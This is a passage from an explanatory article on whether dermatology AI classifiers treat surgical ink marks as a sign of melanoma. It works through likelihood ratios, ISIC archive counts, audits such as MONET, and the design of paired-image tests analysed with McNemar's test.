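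In an invented collection of 1,000 melanomas and 9,000 nevi, 40% of the melanomas and 5% of the nevi have marks beside them. The prior odds of melanoma are 1/9, and the likelihood ratio for a mark is 0.40/0.05, or 8. The posterior odds for a marked lesion are therefore 8/9, a probability of 8/17, or 47%. The counts give the same answer, since 400 of the 850 marked lesions are melanomas.

| | Melanomas | Nevi | Share that are melanomas |
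|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 400 | 450 | 47% |
| Unmarked | 600 | 8,550 | 6.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

Training rewards a network for using this difference. A network that could detect nothing in the pictures would do best by scoring each one 0.10, and its average penalty, by the training formula given earlier, would be 0.325. If it could detect only ink, it would do best by scoring marked pictures 0.47 and unmarked ones 0.066, which would reduce the average penalty by 14%, to 0.280, without its learning anything about melanoma.

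A real CNN also gets the lesion as input, which should make the ink less useful. Doctors mark lesions partly because of how they look, so some of the information in a mark is already in the pigment pattern. Among lesions that look equally alarming, doctors may mark melanomas and nevi at similar rates. But a doctor can also feel the lesion and ask whether it has changed, and a mark may reflect those findings too. Ink is also a far simpler pattern than an irregular pigment network, so a CNN could plausibly learn to use ink before it learns to interpret the lesion well.

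### Where the nevi came from

The doctors in the example could produce the likelihood ratio of 8 without being able to tell which of the lesions they remove are melanomas. Suppose they plan to remove every melanoma but only 1,125 of the 9,000 nevi, and they mark 40% of these melanomas and 40% of these nevi. They then mark 400 melanomas and 450 nevi, as in the table. The ratio is 8 only because they never mark the other 7,875 nevi, which they don't plan to remove.

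With the same marking habit, the ratio depends only on the share of nevi in the collection that doctors removed.

| Nevi removed as suspicious | Marked nevi | Likelihood ratio | Melanomas among marked lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 450 | 8 | 47% |
| 25% | 900 | 4 | 31% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 2 | 18% |
| 100% | 3,600 | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, doctors found every nevus suspicious enough to remove and marked 40% of them, as they did with the melanomas. Although 4,000 pictures contain ink, a marked lesion is then no more likely to be a melanoma than any other lesion in the collection.

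The choice of benign lesions therefore matters as much as doctors' marking habits. If a collection's developers require a pathology report for every nevus, they get nevi that someone removed, and the ratio should be fairly close to 1. But they also leave out the ordinary moles that make up most of what a doctor sees. Adding moles diagnosed by eye makes the collection more realistic, but it also adds thousands of benign pictures, most without surgical ink.

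Polesie and colleagues used a collection similar to the last row of the table. They trained a CNN on close-up photographs to distinguish invasive melanomas from melanomas in situ, and kept pictures with surgical markings. Doctors had removed all 1,551 lesions. The team acknowledged that surgeons might outline thick melanomas more often, but doubted that, among lesions already chosen for removal, surgeons mark invasive melanomas more often than other pigment-cell lesions. The team is experienced, but this is an opinion without a count to support it, and the collection contained no nevi to check it against.

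The ratio among removed lesions could differ from 1. A doctor who strongly suspects melanoma may refer the patient to a surgeon and mark the lesion for the handover. If a mole only rubs on a collar, the same doctor might remove it that afternoon without drawing anything. That would push the ratio above 1. At a clinic that dots moles for follow-up, the ratio could be below 1. If 20% of its nevi and 5% of its melanomas carried marks, the ratio would be 0.25, and in a collection with 10% melanomas, only 2.7% of the marked lesions would be melanomas. A network trained there could learn to treat ink as a sign that a lesion is benign.

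A ratio learned from one collection can cause harm in a clinic where it does not hold. Suppose a network has learned to multiply the odds of melanoma by 8 whenever it detects ink, and a surgical clinic uses it on lesions that are all due for removal, where the true ratio is 1. A marked nevus whose appearance alone warrants a score of 0.15 gets 0.59. At a threshold of 0.5, every marked nevus whose appearance warrants a score above 0.11 becomes a false alarm.

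Even so, a ratio of 8 is too small to explain the most extreme result from Heidelberg. Multiplying the odds by 8 would have raised the score of the nevus that started at 0.001 to only 0.008, but with ink it scored 0.981, which means the odds rose by a factor of about 50,000. For marking habits to produce that ratio, ink would have to appear on, for example, half of all melanomas and only one nevus in 100,000. More likely, the score does not behave like a probability. Neural networks often give scores that are too extreme, and the manufacturer describes the score as a measure of similarity. The size of the jump is therefore a poor guide to how often ink accompanied melanomas in the training images.

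## Did the classifier learn the link from its training images?

Winkler and colleagues suspect that Moleanalyzer-Pro learned to associate ink with melanoma because melanomas were inked more often than nevi in its training images. Doctors' marking habits make this plausible, but it is a conjecture. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) reports that the network and its training images are proprietary, and there appears to be no public count of how many of the images contain ink.

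An imbalance of this kind would be enough to produce the effect. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained a network on public images that they had deliberately skewed so that ink was associated with melanoma. The network did worse on the inked Heidelberg images than on the plain ones. There is only indirect evidence about whether the device's own training images were skewed in the same way.

### Counts of ink in the ISIC archive

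Winkler and colleagues checked their conjecture against the public ISIC archive. They found ink in 52 of 2,169 melanoma pictures (2.4%) and 214 of 9,303 nevus pictures (2.3%). The likelihood ratio for ink is therefore 1.04 (95% confidence interval about 0.77 to 1.41). Melanomas made up 19.5% of the marked lesions and 18.9% of all lesions. Ink would barely help a network trained on these pictures alone to tell melanomas from nevi.

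A later count also found that ink is rare in the archive. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 25,331 pictures in the archive's 2019 challenge set by eye and found ink in 621 (2.5%), rulers in 3,445 and dark corners in 9,187. The ink was red, blue, purple, green or black, and some of it lay on the lesion itself.

Wegley and colleagues do not divide the 621 pictures by diagnosis, but they have published an outline of the ink in each one under the picture's ISIC name, so anyone could match the outlines to the archive's diagnoses. Dividing the pictures by ink colour would also be worthwhile. If surgeons outlined suspicious lesions in violet and other doctors dotted harmless moles in black, violet ink could predict melanoma even though ink in general did not.

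Two other studies give correlations between ink and diagnosis. For *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand in 2,594 pictures from the archive's 2018 challenge. They call the correlations with malignancy modest. Their slides for the paper give −0.07 for ink, 0.10 for rulers and −0.13 for patches stuck to the skin, so ink was slightly more common beside benign lesions in that set. Chance alone would rarely produce a correlation as far from zero as −0.07 in a set this size.

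In the larger 2019 set, the correlation was slightly positive. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.023 for 12,360 training pictures and 0.030 for 6,182 test pictures. Programs trained on the hand-labelled pictures labelled the ink. Random labelling errors would pull the correlation towards zero, but if the programs sometimes mistook the blue areas of a melanoma for ink, that would push it up.

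### What a correlation of 0.02 can hide

A correlation of 0.023 looks like nothing, but when ink is rare even a strong link produces a small correlation. For two yes-or-no variables, such as ink and melanoma, the correlation is

*r* = (*a* − *b*) × √[*m*(1 − *m*) / *q*(1 − *q*)],

where *a* is the share of melanomas with ink, *b* the share of benign lesions with ink, *m* the share of melanomas in the collection and *q* the share of pictures with ink. The table applies the formula to an invented collection in which 2.45% of the pictures have ink, as in the count by Wegley and colleagues, and a fifth show melanomas.

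| Likelihood ratio for ink | Melanomas with ink | Benign lesions with ink | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 1.4 | 3.2% | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0.09 |
| 8 | 8.2% | 1.0% | 0.18 |
| ink on melanomas only | 12.3% | 0% | 0.32 |

Even if every marked lesion were a melanoma, the correlation would be only 0.32. The correlations of 0.023 and 0.030 correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 1.4 and 1.5, near the upper end of the range from the Heidelberg count. Ink may therefore be a weak sign of melanoma in the 2019 set.

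A ratio of 1.4 is still far too small to explain the rise in the device's scores. A network that multiplied the odds of melanoma by 1.4 whenever it detected ink would raise a score of 0.15 to 0.20, but ink raised the mean score of the Heidelberg nevi from 0.16 to 0.54. If the device did learn the link from an imbalance in its training images, those images were probably much more lopsided than the archive.

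### The MONET audit

Counting artefacts by hand is slow, so researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford built a program called MONET to help. They published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, after a 2023 preprint. They trained it on more than 100,000 pairs of skin images and texts from medical articles and textbooks, according to *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems*, a news item from the University of Washington's Allen School. MONET converts an image or a phrase into a list of numbers (a vector), and an image's vector is close to the vectors of phrases that describe it.

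The MONET team used the program to compare 10,091 malignant with 61,151 benign pictures from the ISIC archive. They averaged the vectors of each group and scored each concept by

score = (malignant average − benign average) · concept vector,

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score means that the concept fits the malignant pictures better. The team tested 56 concepts, including purple ink.

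Purple ink was not among the five concepts most typical of malignant pictures (ulcer, erosion, warty, pinkish colour and blue colour) or the five most typical of benign pictures. Orange stickers came first on the benign list. Doctors had used them mostly on children, whose lesions are usually benign, so the stickers are a proxy for the "benign" label.

MONET retrieved pictures with purple pen marks from the archive, and the team warned that such marks might lead a network to associate purple ink with malignancy. But a gallery of the best matches shows only that inked pictures exist, not whether the lesions in them are more often malignant.

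Ink's absence from the top five is weak evidence too. The score depends on group averages, so an artefact in 2% of the pictures can hardly change it. If 6% of the malignant and 2% of the benign pictures had ink, the likelihood ratio would be 3, but the difference between the groups would be only 4 percentage points. The difference for ulcers or a pinkish colour could easily be larger. Hand counts are therefore better evidence about ink than the audit's ranking.

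### From the archive to the device

The archive does not have the imbalance that the conjecture requires, but this is only weak evidence about the device. Winkler and colleagues checked 11,472 pictures for ink. The device's training set had more than 120,000, so even if it included all of these pictures, they would make up less than a tenth of it.

The remaining pictures could differ considerably, because correlations in skin images vary between hospitals. The MONET team compared the archive's two largest groups of pictures, from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona. A red colour was more typical of benign lesions in Vienna and of malignant ones in Barcelona. A network the team trained on the Vienna pictures had an AUC of 0.885 on other pictures from Vienna but only 0.707 on those from Barcelona. In one group of reddish Barcelona pictures, it misclassified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign,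 as one would expect if it had learned Vienna's correlation. Ink could likewise be correlated with melanoma at the clinics that supplied the device's images but not in the archive as a whole.

The choice of benign lesions could also have created an imbalance. The device's developers may have included many ordinary moles that nobody planned to remove, and few of those would have had ink markings.

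The archive counts also leave out basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, which surgeons often mark. Winkler and colleagues compared melanomas with nevi, and Bissoto and colleagues removed these carcinomas before calculating their correlations. If the developers of the 2019 version counted them as malignant during training, ink around them would have strengthened the link between ink and a high score, whatever the ratio between melanomas and nevi.

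Networks of the device's design can certainly learn from the area around a lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained the device's base network, Inception-v4, on ISIC images with a black box over the lesion. The box usually covered about 70% of the image. The network still reached an AUC of 0.71, against 0.86 on whole images. Something outside the lesion must therefore have been correlated with the diagnosis, although ink can hardly have contributed much.

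Bissoto and colleagues (2020) offer two possible reasons. A network may combine several weak cues, such as rulers, hair and dark corners, that together predict the label fairly well. Or, as they think more likely, the useful cues may be differences between cameras or procedures that people don't notice. Neither reason explains the Heidelberg result, because the ink there changed scores while the lesion stayed the same.

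The company could test the conjecture by counting the inked pictures in the device's training set. If random samples of 5,000 malignant and 5,000 benign pictures each had ink in 2% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio would run from about 0.76 to 1.32, which would rule out a strong overall imbalance. If the count revealed an imbalance, the developers could remove the inked pictures or even out their labels, retrain the network and score the Heidelberg nevi with the new version. If imbalance was the cause, most of the 41 extra false alarms should disappear.

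### Ink as a clue only beside some lesions

A network can learn to use ink even when ink is equally common on melanomas and nevi, if whether ink indicates melanoma depends on how the lesion looks. In the hypothetical collection below, surgeons sometimes outline irregular lesions they intend to remove, and other doctors dot ordinary nevi for follow-up.

| Appearance of lesion | Melanomas with ink | Nevi with ink | Likelihood ratio |
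|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 20 of 800 | 5 of 1,000 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 0 of 200 | 175 of 8,000 | 0 |
| All | 20 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 1 |

In the ISIC archive, ink appears in about 2% of images in both diagnostic groups. These similar shares do not rule out a link between ink and diagnosis that depends on the lesion's appearance, either in the archive or in the device's training set. If such a link existed, a network could lower its training penalty by raising the score when ink accompanied an irregular lesion and lowering it when ink accompanied an ordinary one.

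If the device had learned such a rule, ink should raise the scores of irregular nevi and either lower the scores of ordinary nevi or leave them unchanged. That would be consistent with the Heidelberg test, in which the scores of some nevi did not change. However, ink may have affected how the network processed those nevi without visibly changing their scores.

The nevus whose score rose from 0.001 to 0.981 with ink is evidence against the rule that ink matters only beside irregular lesions. If the rule held, a nevus with such a low initial score should have been among the least affected. But this is only one case, and the network might have responded to some feature that barely affected the score without ink.

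*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of ink can depend on context in a very different kind of program, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a general model that answers questions about images. The researchers asked it whether lesions were benign or malignant. Adding purple dots to computer-generated pictures of plain skin raised the probability of the answer "malignant" on both light and dark skin. When the researchers included example pictures with diagnoses in the question, the dots still had this effect on dark skin but no longer on light skin.

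Janizek and colleagues suggest that the examples may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin types. The device takes no such examples, so their result shows only that a program's response to ink can vary and that ink can raise a score on otherwise plain skin.

The Heidelberg team could test for this kind of dependence with the scores they already have. For each nevus, they could convert both scores back to the network's internal value *z* and check whether the rise was larger for nevi that already had higher scores without the mark. A cleaner test would be to paste an identical mark beside many lesions and onto bare skin. If *z* rose by about the same amount everywhere, the mark's effect would not depend on the lesion.

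### Violet ink and the blue of melanomas

The device may have learned nothing about ink. Some melanomas have a blue-grey veil, and a network that learned from melanomas in its training images to treat blue as a sign of the disease might respond to violet ink in the same way. This could happen even if ink were equally common beside melanomas and benign lesions in those images, which would make its likelihood ratio exactly 1.

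The MONET audit gives this some support, since blue was one of the five concepts most typical of malignant pictures in the archive. A network trained on such pictures could classify them more accurately by using blue. But some of that blue may have been ink, so the ranking does not prove that the colour came from the lesions.

Programs can also fail to separate ink from real signs of disease. To find out what influenced OpenFlamingo, Janizek and colleagues used a second program to label pictures with medical terms, then looked for matching patterns inside OpenFlamingo. One pattern was labelled "purpura/petechiae", which are purple or red spots caused by bleeding under the skin. The pictures that activated it most strongly showed blue or purple ink. A program might similarly mistake ink for a blue-grey veil, though purpura is not a sign of melanoma and the label came from the second program,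 not OpenFlamingo.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined the internal units of a skin lesion network and found one that responded to blue sticking plasters. The network used this unit as strong evidence for "other" diagnoses, not for melanoma, so it did not treat everything blue as a sign of melanoma. It had apparently learned which diagnoses blue plasters appeared with in its training images. Under the imbalance conjecture, the device learned about ink in the same way. However, a plaster is a large, even patch, and a thin or blurred line of ink might look more like part of a lesion.

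The resemblance might also be in shape. Bissoto and colleagues took pictures with various artefacts and looked for those their network represented most similarly. The matches for an inked picture included pictures without ink. The network seemed to respond to oval outlines, whether formed by ink, dark corners, gel bubbles or the border of a large lesion. If the device did the same, a circle drawn around a nevus might resemble a larger lesion and raise the score more than a few dots would.

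A researcher could separate colour from shape by altering the ink digitally. Some copies of a picture could show the same line in violet, green, red and black, and others the same amount of violet as a circle, a straight line or scattered dots. If the violet line raised scores and the green one did not, colour would matter. But this would not rule out an imbalance in the training images, because most of their ink may also have been violet.

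Testing the device with blue objects other than ink would help answer this. If a plain blue disc or a strip of blue tape raised the scores as much as a pen line of the same colour and area, resemblance would be the better explanation. If only pen marks raised them, the device would probably have learned something specific to ink.

### Ink as an unfamiliar object

Networks can produce erratic outputs for images unlike those in their training set. If the device's training images had contained little or no ink, the network would not have learned to ignore it, and ink might have changed the scores for reasons unrelated to diagnosis.

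If ink was unfamiliar to the network, its training set must have been unusually free of it. At the rate Winkler and colleagues found in the archive, 120,000 pictures would include nearly 2,800 with ink. The developers may have screened out marked pictures, but they would have had to check a very large collection. The network may still have been unfamiliar with the fresh, heavy marks in the Heidelberg pictures if most of the inked training pictures had only faint dots at the edge.

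An erratic response to ink should also raise some scores and lower others. The rise in the nevus scores is weak evidence against an erratic response, since most were close to 0 on clean skin and had little room to fall. The melanoma scores are better evidence. Most were close to 1 on clean skin, so an erratic response should have lowered some of them, but with ink their mean rose and the one missed melanoma moved above the threshold. There were only 23 melanomas, and a fall in *z* may barely change a score near 1. Even so, the results look more like a consistent shift towards "malignant" than random changes.

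The 17 nevi that the classifier mistook for melanoma on clean skin provide another check, because their scores could fall a long way. If ink consistently raised scores, nearly all 17 should have stayed above 0.5 when the dermatologists added it, whereas an erratic response should have brought several below that threshold.

In the scale bar experiment on a later version of the device, only some manufacturers' bars did harm, which is harder to interpret. The harmful designs may have been unfamiliar to the network, or they may have appeared mostly beside melanomas in its training images. Public data give some support for such an imbalance with rulers, but not with ink. In the archive, rulers are somewhat more common beside malignant lesions, with correlations of 0.10 in the hand-labelled set and 0.14 to 0.16 in the larger one.

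A researcher could test whether any unfamiliar object raises the scores by placing objects that no clinic uses, such as a green triangle or a checked strip, beside the same nevi and melanomas. If these raised scores as much as ink, there would be little reason to think the device had learned anything specific about surgical pens. Anyone with the software and suitable pictures could try this. Counting the training images that contain ink, or retraining the network on images without it, would need the company's cooperation.

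## Do other classifiers react to ink, and how can one test for it?

Several research classifiers respond to surgical ink, though not all in the same direction. Moleanalyzer-Pro appears to be the only commercial device with a published ink test, and that test covers only the version that the Heidelberg team ran in 2018.

### Commercial devices

Researchers have since tested later versions of Moleanalyzer-Pro with scale bars and with repeated photographs, but apparently not with ink. According to FotoFinder's product page, the online version shows a heat map beside the score, partly so that users can see whether artefacts influenced it. The heat map can't replace scoring the lesion without the ink.

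The closest thing to a test of other products is a 2023 audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. It covered five classifiers. Two were smartphone apps for the public, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. A third, ModelDerm 2018, was an academic forerunner of a CE-marked product, and the other two were reproductions of well-known research models.

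The team trained an image generator to alter each photograph slightly until the classifier's output changed, producing one version classified as benign and one classified as malignant. Two dermatologists then independently recorded the differences, without knowing which version was which. Across thousands of comparisons, darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers.

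Ink was not among the most influential features that DeGrave and colleagues report, but this is weak evidence about whether ink would change the scores. The generator learned to make realistic changes to typical pictures, and if only a few per cent of those pictures have ink, it will seldom add any. DeGrave and colleagues caution that the method gives limited information about features that rarely appear. They did find, however, that some of the classifiers, most clearly the one modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition, gave higher scores to lesions with a blue-white veil, which violet ink may resemble.

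The two apps would be fairly easy to test for a reaction to ink. DeGrave and colleagues extracted the networks from the Android installation files and rebuilt them in their own software, where the outputs closely matched those of the originals. Anyone who did the same could score thousands of marked and unmarked pictures in an afternoon. The marketed version of ModelDerm would be harder to test this way because its developers declined to release the network.

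### Marked lesions in the ISIC 2019 challenge

The largest set of figures on ink comes from the 2019 ISIC challenge, a public competition in which 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 dermoscopic pictures and submitted diagnoses for 8,238 others. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the challenge in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy*. Medical students noted which test pictures had pen marks anywhere in the frame. The table shows average results for the 25 best algorithms, which had to choose among nine diagnostic categories.

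| True diagnosis | Correct, no pen | Correct, pen | Called melanoma, no pen | Called melanoma, pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 71% | 53% | 71% | 53% |
| Nevus | 82% | 76% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Benign keratosis | 57% | 41% | 11% | 13% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 84% | 75% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Actinic keratosis | 53% | 50% | 10% | 1.4% |

If these algorithms had treated ink as a sign of melanoma, the last column should be higher than the one before it in every row. It is slightly higher for nevi and benign keratoses (harmless growths of the outer skin), but much lower for actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage). For melanomas it is 18 percentage points lower. This is the opposite of what the Heidelberg result would suggest, and more dangerous because it can mean missed melanomas.

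However, the marked and unmarked melanomas were different lesions, and doctors may have marked melanomas that were harder to recognise anyway. Pale melanomas, for example, have little pigment and a vague edge that a surgeon might want to outline. The algorithms recognised only 46% of melanomas without pigment and called 27% of them basal cell carcinoma. They also called 9.8% of the marked melanomas basal cell carcinoma, compared with 3.3% of the unmarked ones. If extra pale melanomas caused that whole increase, they would account for roughly 7 points of the 18-point difference.

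Pale melanomas cannot explain the rest, because the algorithms hardly ever called them nevi. The algorithms called 23% of the marked melanomas nevi, compared with 13% of the unmarked ones. Differences between clinics are not a good explanation either, because the algorithms recognised between 68% and 75% of the melanomas from each of the four main sources, but only 53% of the marked ones. The marked melanomas may have been early ones that looked like moles, or the ink may have interfered. The published averages are not enough to tell which, and they come without confidence intervals.

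One can use the same figures to roughly estimate how common the marks were in this collection. The overall rate for each diagnosis is a weighted average of the rates with and without pen marks, so one can work backwards to the weights. By this estimate, about 6% of the melanomas had pen marks, compared with 17% of the nevi, 30% of the basal cell carcinomas and 45% of the actinic keratoses.

These rates are also far above the 2.5% that Wegley and colleagues found in the challenge's training pictures. The students may have counted fainter marks, or the clinics that supplied the test pictures may have marked more lesions. If the difference is real, ink was much more common in the test pictures than in the training pictures, and a general loss of accuracy in the algorithms would not be surprising.

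### A network that treated ink as pigment

In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) studied 12,563 ordinary, non-dermoscopic close-ups, most of which included a mark showing where to take a biopsy. Ink was present beside 58% of the melanomas and 48% of the nevi, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. It was even more common beside basal cell carcinomas (74%) and actinic keratoses (76%).

The team trained a network of standard design to distinguish seven categories of lesion. A second program traced the ink in every picture, and the researchers measured what share of each heat map's intensity fell on the inked pixels. Averaging this share over many pictures avoids judging the network from a few striking maps.

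The heat on ink was greatest for melanoma, and possibly for nevi and seborrhoeic keratoses. The researchers then checked whether heat on ink was associated with errors. As they included images with more heat on the ink, accuracy rose for melanomas and seborrhoeic keratoses and fell for the other diagnoses. The network therefore seemed to treat ink as evidence for melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis.

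If the network had simply learned how often ink accompanies each diagnosis, ink should instead have shifted its predictions towards basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis, where it was most common. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink looks like skin pigment and that the network partly confused the two, though they did not test this. Their result gives some support to the idea that a classifier can respond to ink because of its appearance, even without a strong imbalance in its training images.

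In another check, they blanked out the lesion and the skin, leaving only the ink on a plain background. The network gave the same diagnosis as before for 52% of the pictures. Some of those matches must be chance, since a network choosing among seven options will sometimes repeat an answer, but a network that relied on the lesion should have changed its answer far more often. After they retrained the network with ink equally common in every category, it switched to "other" for 79% of the blanked pictures.

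In practice, performance was only slightly worse on pictures with ink. The AUC, averaged over the seven categories, was 0.744 with ink and 0.773 without. As in the ISIC challenge, the two groups contained different lesions, so part of the gap may be unrelated to ink.

### Research tests on the same lesions

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei avoided this problem by scoring the Heidelberg pictures, which show every lesion with and without ink. Their network had an AUC of 0.990 on the plain pictures and 0.902 on the marked ones, averaged over six training runs. The drop of 0.088 is nearly twice that of Moleanalyzer-Pro.

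The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary research networks, though, because this network's training set was deliberately skewed. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei deleted every benign picture with ink and added 20 altered copies of each marked malignant picture. They chose this setting to imitate the effect in the commercial device.

Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl (2022) came closer to ordinary conditions in *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts* by cutting artefacts out of real dermoscopic pictures and pasting them onto others. Their main figures pool several artefacts and do not show results for ink separately. In *OASIS*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2026) describe a similar tool, apparently by Katsch and colleagues, that adds bubbles, rulers and ink marks.

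Katsch and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. This area summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of positive calls that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity), much as the AUC does for sensitivity and false alarms. When every test picture had a pasted artefact, the area fell by 0.030 for ResNet-34, a plain image classifier; by 0.045 for Faster R-CNN, which first finds a box around the lesion; and by only 0.011 for Mask R-CNN, which also traces the lesion's outline. The changes were statistically significant only when at least 40% of the test pictures had artefacts.

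These losses are small compared with the fall in specificity at Heidelberg, but the measures differ, and the area under the curve can change little even when specificity at one threshold changes a lot. Katsch and colleagues also found that performance dropped when they pasted artefacts onto only one class of lesion in the training set.

Janizek and colleagues appear to have run the only ink test so far on a program that takes both pictures and text. They tested OpenFlamingo, a small model that is not a product for diagnosing skin cancer. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the much larger models that patients now show their moles to, or of the newer "foundation" models, which developers train on very large collections of medical images and then adapt to particular tasks.

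### Photographing the same lesion twice, then marking it

The results from the ISIC challenge are hard to interpret because nobody photographed the marked melanomas without their marks. A sound test uses paired images of the same lesion that differ only in the presence of ink. The doctor photographs the lesion on clean skin, draws the mark, and photographs the lesion again with the same dermatoscope, magnification and orientation.

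It helps to photograph the clean skin twice before drawing on it. Comparing the two photographs shows how often a new photograph alone changes the classifier's verdict, as it did in 7.5% of cases for Zimmermann and colleagues, so that these changes are not mistaken for an effect of ink. The comparison would also reveal any drift caused by pressing the dermatoscope repeatedly against the skin.

Patients about to have a lesion removed are good candidates for such a test. Their doctors will draw on the skin anyway, so the marks are the kind that occur in practice, and a pathologist will examine every lesion afterwards, so the team could then sort the photographs by diagnosis. That would give melanomas with real ink, which the 2019 study lacked, and nevi with a firm diagnosis. The test should also include ordinary moles from follow-up clinics, because they have the lowest scores and would show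 whether ink can cause a false alarm on an obviously harmless mole.

### Melanomas with room to move

Most of the Heidelberg melanomas scored too close to 1 on clean skin to show much about ink's effect. Suppose a mark moves the network's internal value *z* by 2 units. A melanoma that starts at 0.99 goes to 0.999 if the mark raises *z*, or to 0.93 if it lowers *z*, and the device calls it malignant either way. The same shift moves a melanoma that starts at 0.50 to 0.88 or 0.12.

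A test therefore needs melanomas that score between about 0.2 and 0.8 on clean skin. The challenge results make this more important, because they leave open the possibility that ink makes some classifiers miss melanomas, an effect that a test using only obvious melanomas could not detect.

Choosing lesions by their scores can bias the comparison through regression to the mean. If a melanoma scores 0.50 on one photograph, part of that may be due to chance variation in the exposure, and its score on the next photograph will tend to be closer to its usual value. For most melanomas the usual value is higher, so the score would tend to rise between the two photographs even if ink had no effect. Using one clean photograph to select the lesions and another to compare with the marked photograph avoids this bias, which is a further reason to take two clean photographs.

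### Colour, shape, distance and a mark that is not ink

A fuller test would vary the ink's colour (say violet, black and green), its shape (a ring, a line and a group of dots) and its distance from the lesion's edge (say 1, 3 and 6 millimetres). That makes 27 combinations, too many to draw on a patient. Researchers can instead add each one digitally to a copy of the same clean photograph, provided they also draw some of the marks with real pens and check that the scores agree.

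A mark pasted onto a finished photograph does not share the lighting of the skin beneath it, a problem Sizikova and colleagues discuss in connection with hair. Their program, built at the US Food and Drug Administration, avoids this by placing objects on a three-dimensional model of skin before rendering the image. It can produce the same lesion with and without an object, on skin of many tones. So far it can add rulers, calibration charts, dark frames, hair and blood vessels, but not ink. Adding ink would make it possible to test whether a pen line has less effect on dark skin, which could not be tested in the Heidelberg sample because everyone in it had fair skin. However, a classifier might not treat simulated lesions like real ones.

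The test also needs a control mark, to separate the effect of ink from that of any object beside the lesion. The control should be something unlikely to have appeared beside benign or malignant lesions in the training images, such as a strip of plain paper the size of a pen line. The doctor can lay the strip on the skin, photograph it and lift it off before drawing. A coloured sticker would be a poor choice. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes how Nauta and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which only benign lesions had coloured patches, and how adding patches to malignant pictures then led to significantly more misdiagnoses.

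The relevant comparison is then between the inked picture and the picture with the strip. If only the ink raises the scores, it might be worth changing the pen colour or adding a few thousand more marked images to the training data.

Twenty-seven scores from one mole are not independent results, because if a violet ring changes the mole's score, a violet line probably will too. The analysis therefore has to count lesions rather than pictures. Naming one combination in advance as the main test also helps, since testing all 27 will often produce an apparent effect by chance.

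### Each lesion's change as well as the mean

Ink can change individual scores substantially without changing the mean. If a mark raised the scores of ten nevi by 0.6 and lowered those of ten others by 0.6, the mean would stay the same, but 20 patients would get very different results. A report should therefore give each lesion's scores with and without ink, or at least plot them with a line joining each pair.

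The scores need enough decimal places to recover *z*, since 0.0001 and 0.004 both round to 0.00 although their *z* values differ by about 3.7. Internal values from the manufacturer would be even better, if available.

To show how ink affects verdicts, a study needs to report four counts: the lesions classified as malignant in both pictures, in neither, only with ink, and only without ink. Winkler and colleagues published only the totals for each set of pictures, which give the net change but not how many verdicts changed in each direction. The table below fills in the missing counts by assuming that no nevus went from malignant to benign when the dermatologists added ink.

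| | Malignant with ink | Benign with ink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant on clean skin | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Benign on clean skin | 41 | 49 | 90 |
| Total | 58 | 49 | 107 |

### McNemar's test on the Heidelberg nevi

McNemar's test is the standard one for such a table. It leaves out the 17 nevi that the device classified as malignant both times and the 49 it classified as benign both times, because they don't show whether ink shifts verdicts in one direction. Let *b* be the number of nevi that changed from benign to malignant, and *c* the number that changed from malignant to benign. If ink had no effect, the two pictures would be interchangeable, and each changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin.

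The test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

The 1 in the numerator is a continuity correction, a small adjustment for counts being whole numbers. With *b* = 41 and *c* = 0, the statistic is 40²/41, or about 39. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and values above 10.83 at the 0.1% level. The coin comparison leads to the same conclusion, since the chance that 41 fair tosses all land on the same side is about one in a trillion.

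The result would still be far beyond chance if *c* were not zero. At the other extreme, all 17 nevi that were false alarms on clean skin could have been classified as benign with ink. The 58 false alarms with ink would then all be new, so *b* would be 58, *c* would be 17, and the statistic would be 40²/75, or about 21.

Random changes between exposures add about equally to *b* and *c* if both photographs were taken in the same way, so they make the statistic smaller without biasing the test in either direction. A systematic difference between the photographs would bias the test. If the marked photograph were always a little darker, for instance, the test could not separate the effect of the darkness from that of the ink.

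McNemar's test shows whether there was a net effect but not how large it was, so a report should also give the net change with a confidence interval. Here the net change is 41 of 107 nevi, or 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 29 to 48 if no nevi changed in the opposite direction. The test also misses changes that cancel out. If ten nevi became false alarms and ten stopped being false alarms, the net change would be zero even though the ink had altered 20 classifications. Comparing the total number of changes, *b* + *c*, with the number of changes between the two clean photographs would reveal this.

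### How many lesions a test needs

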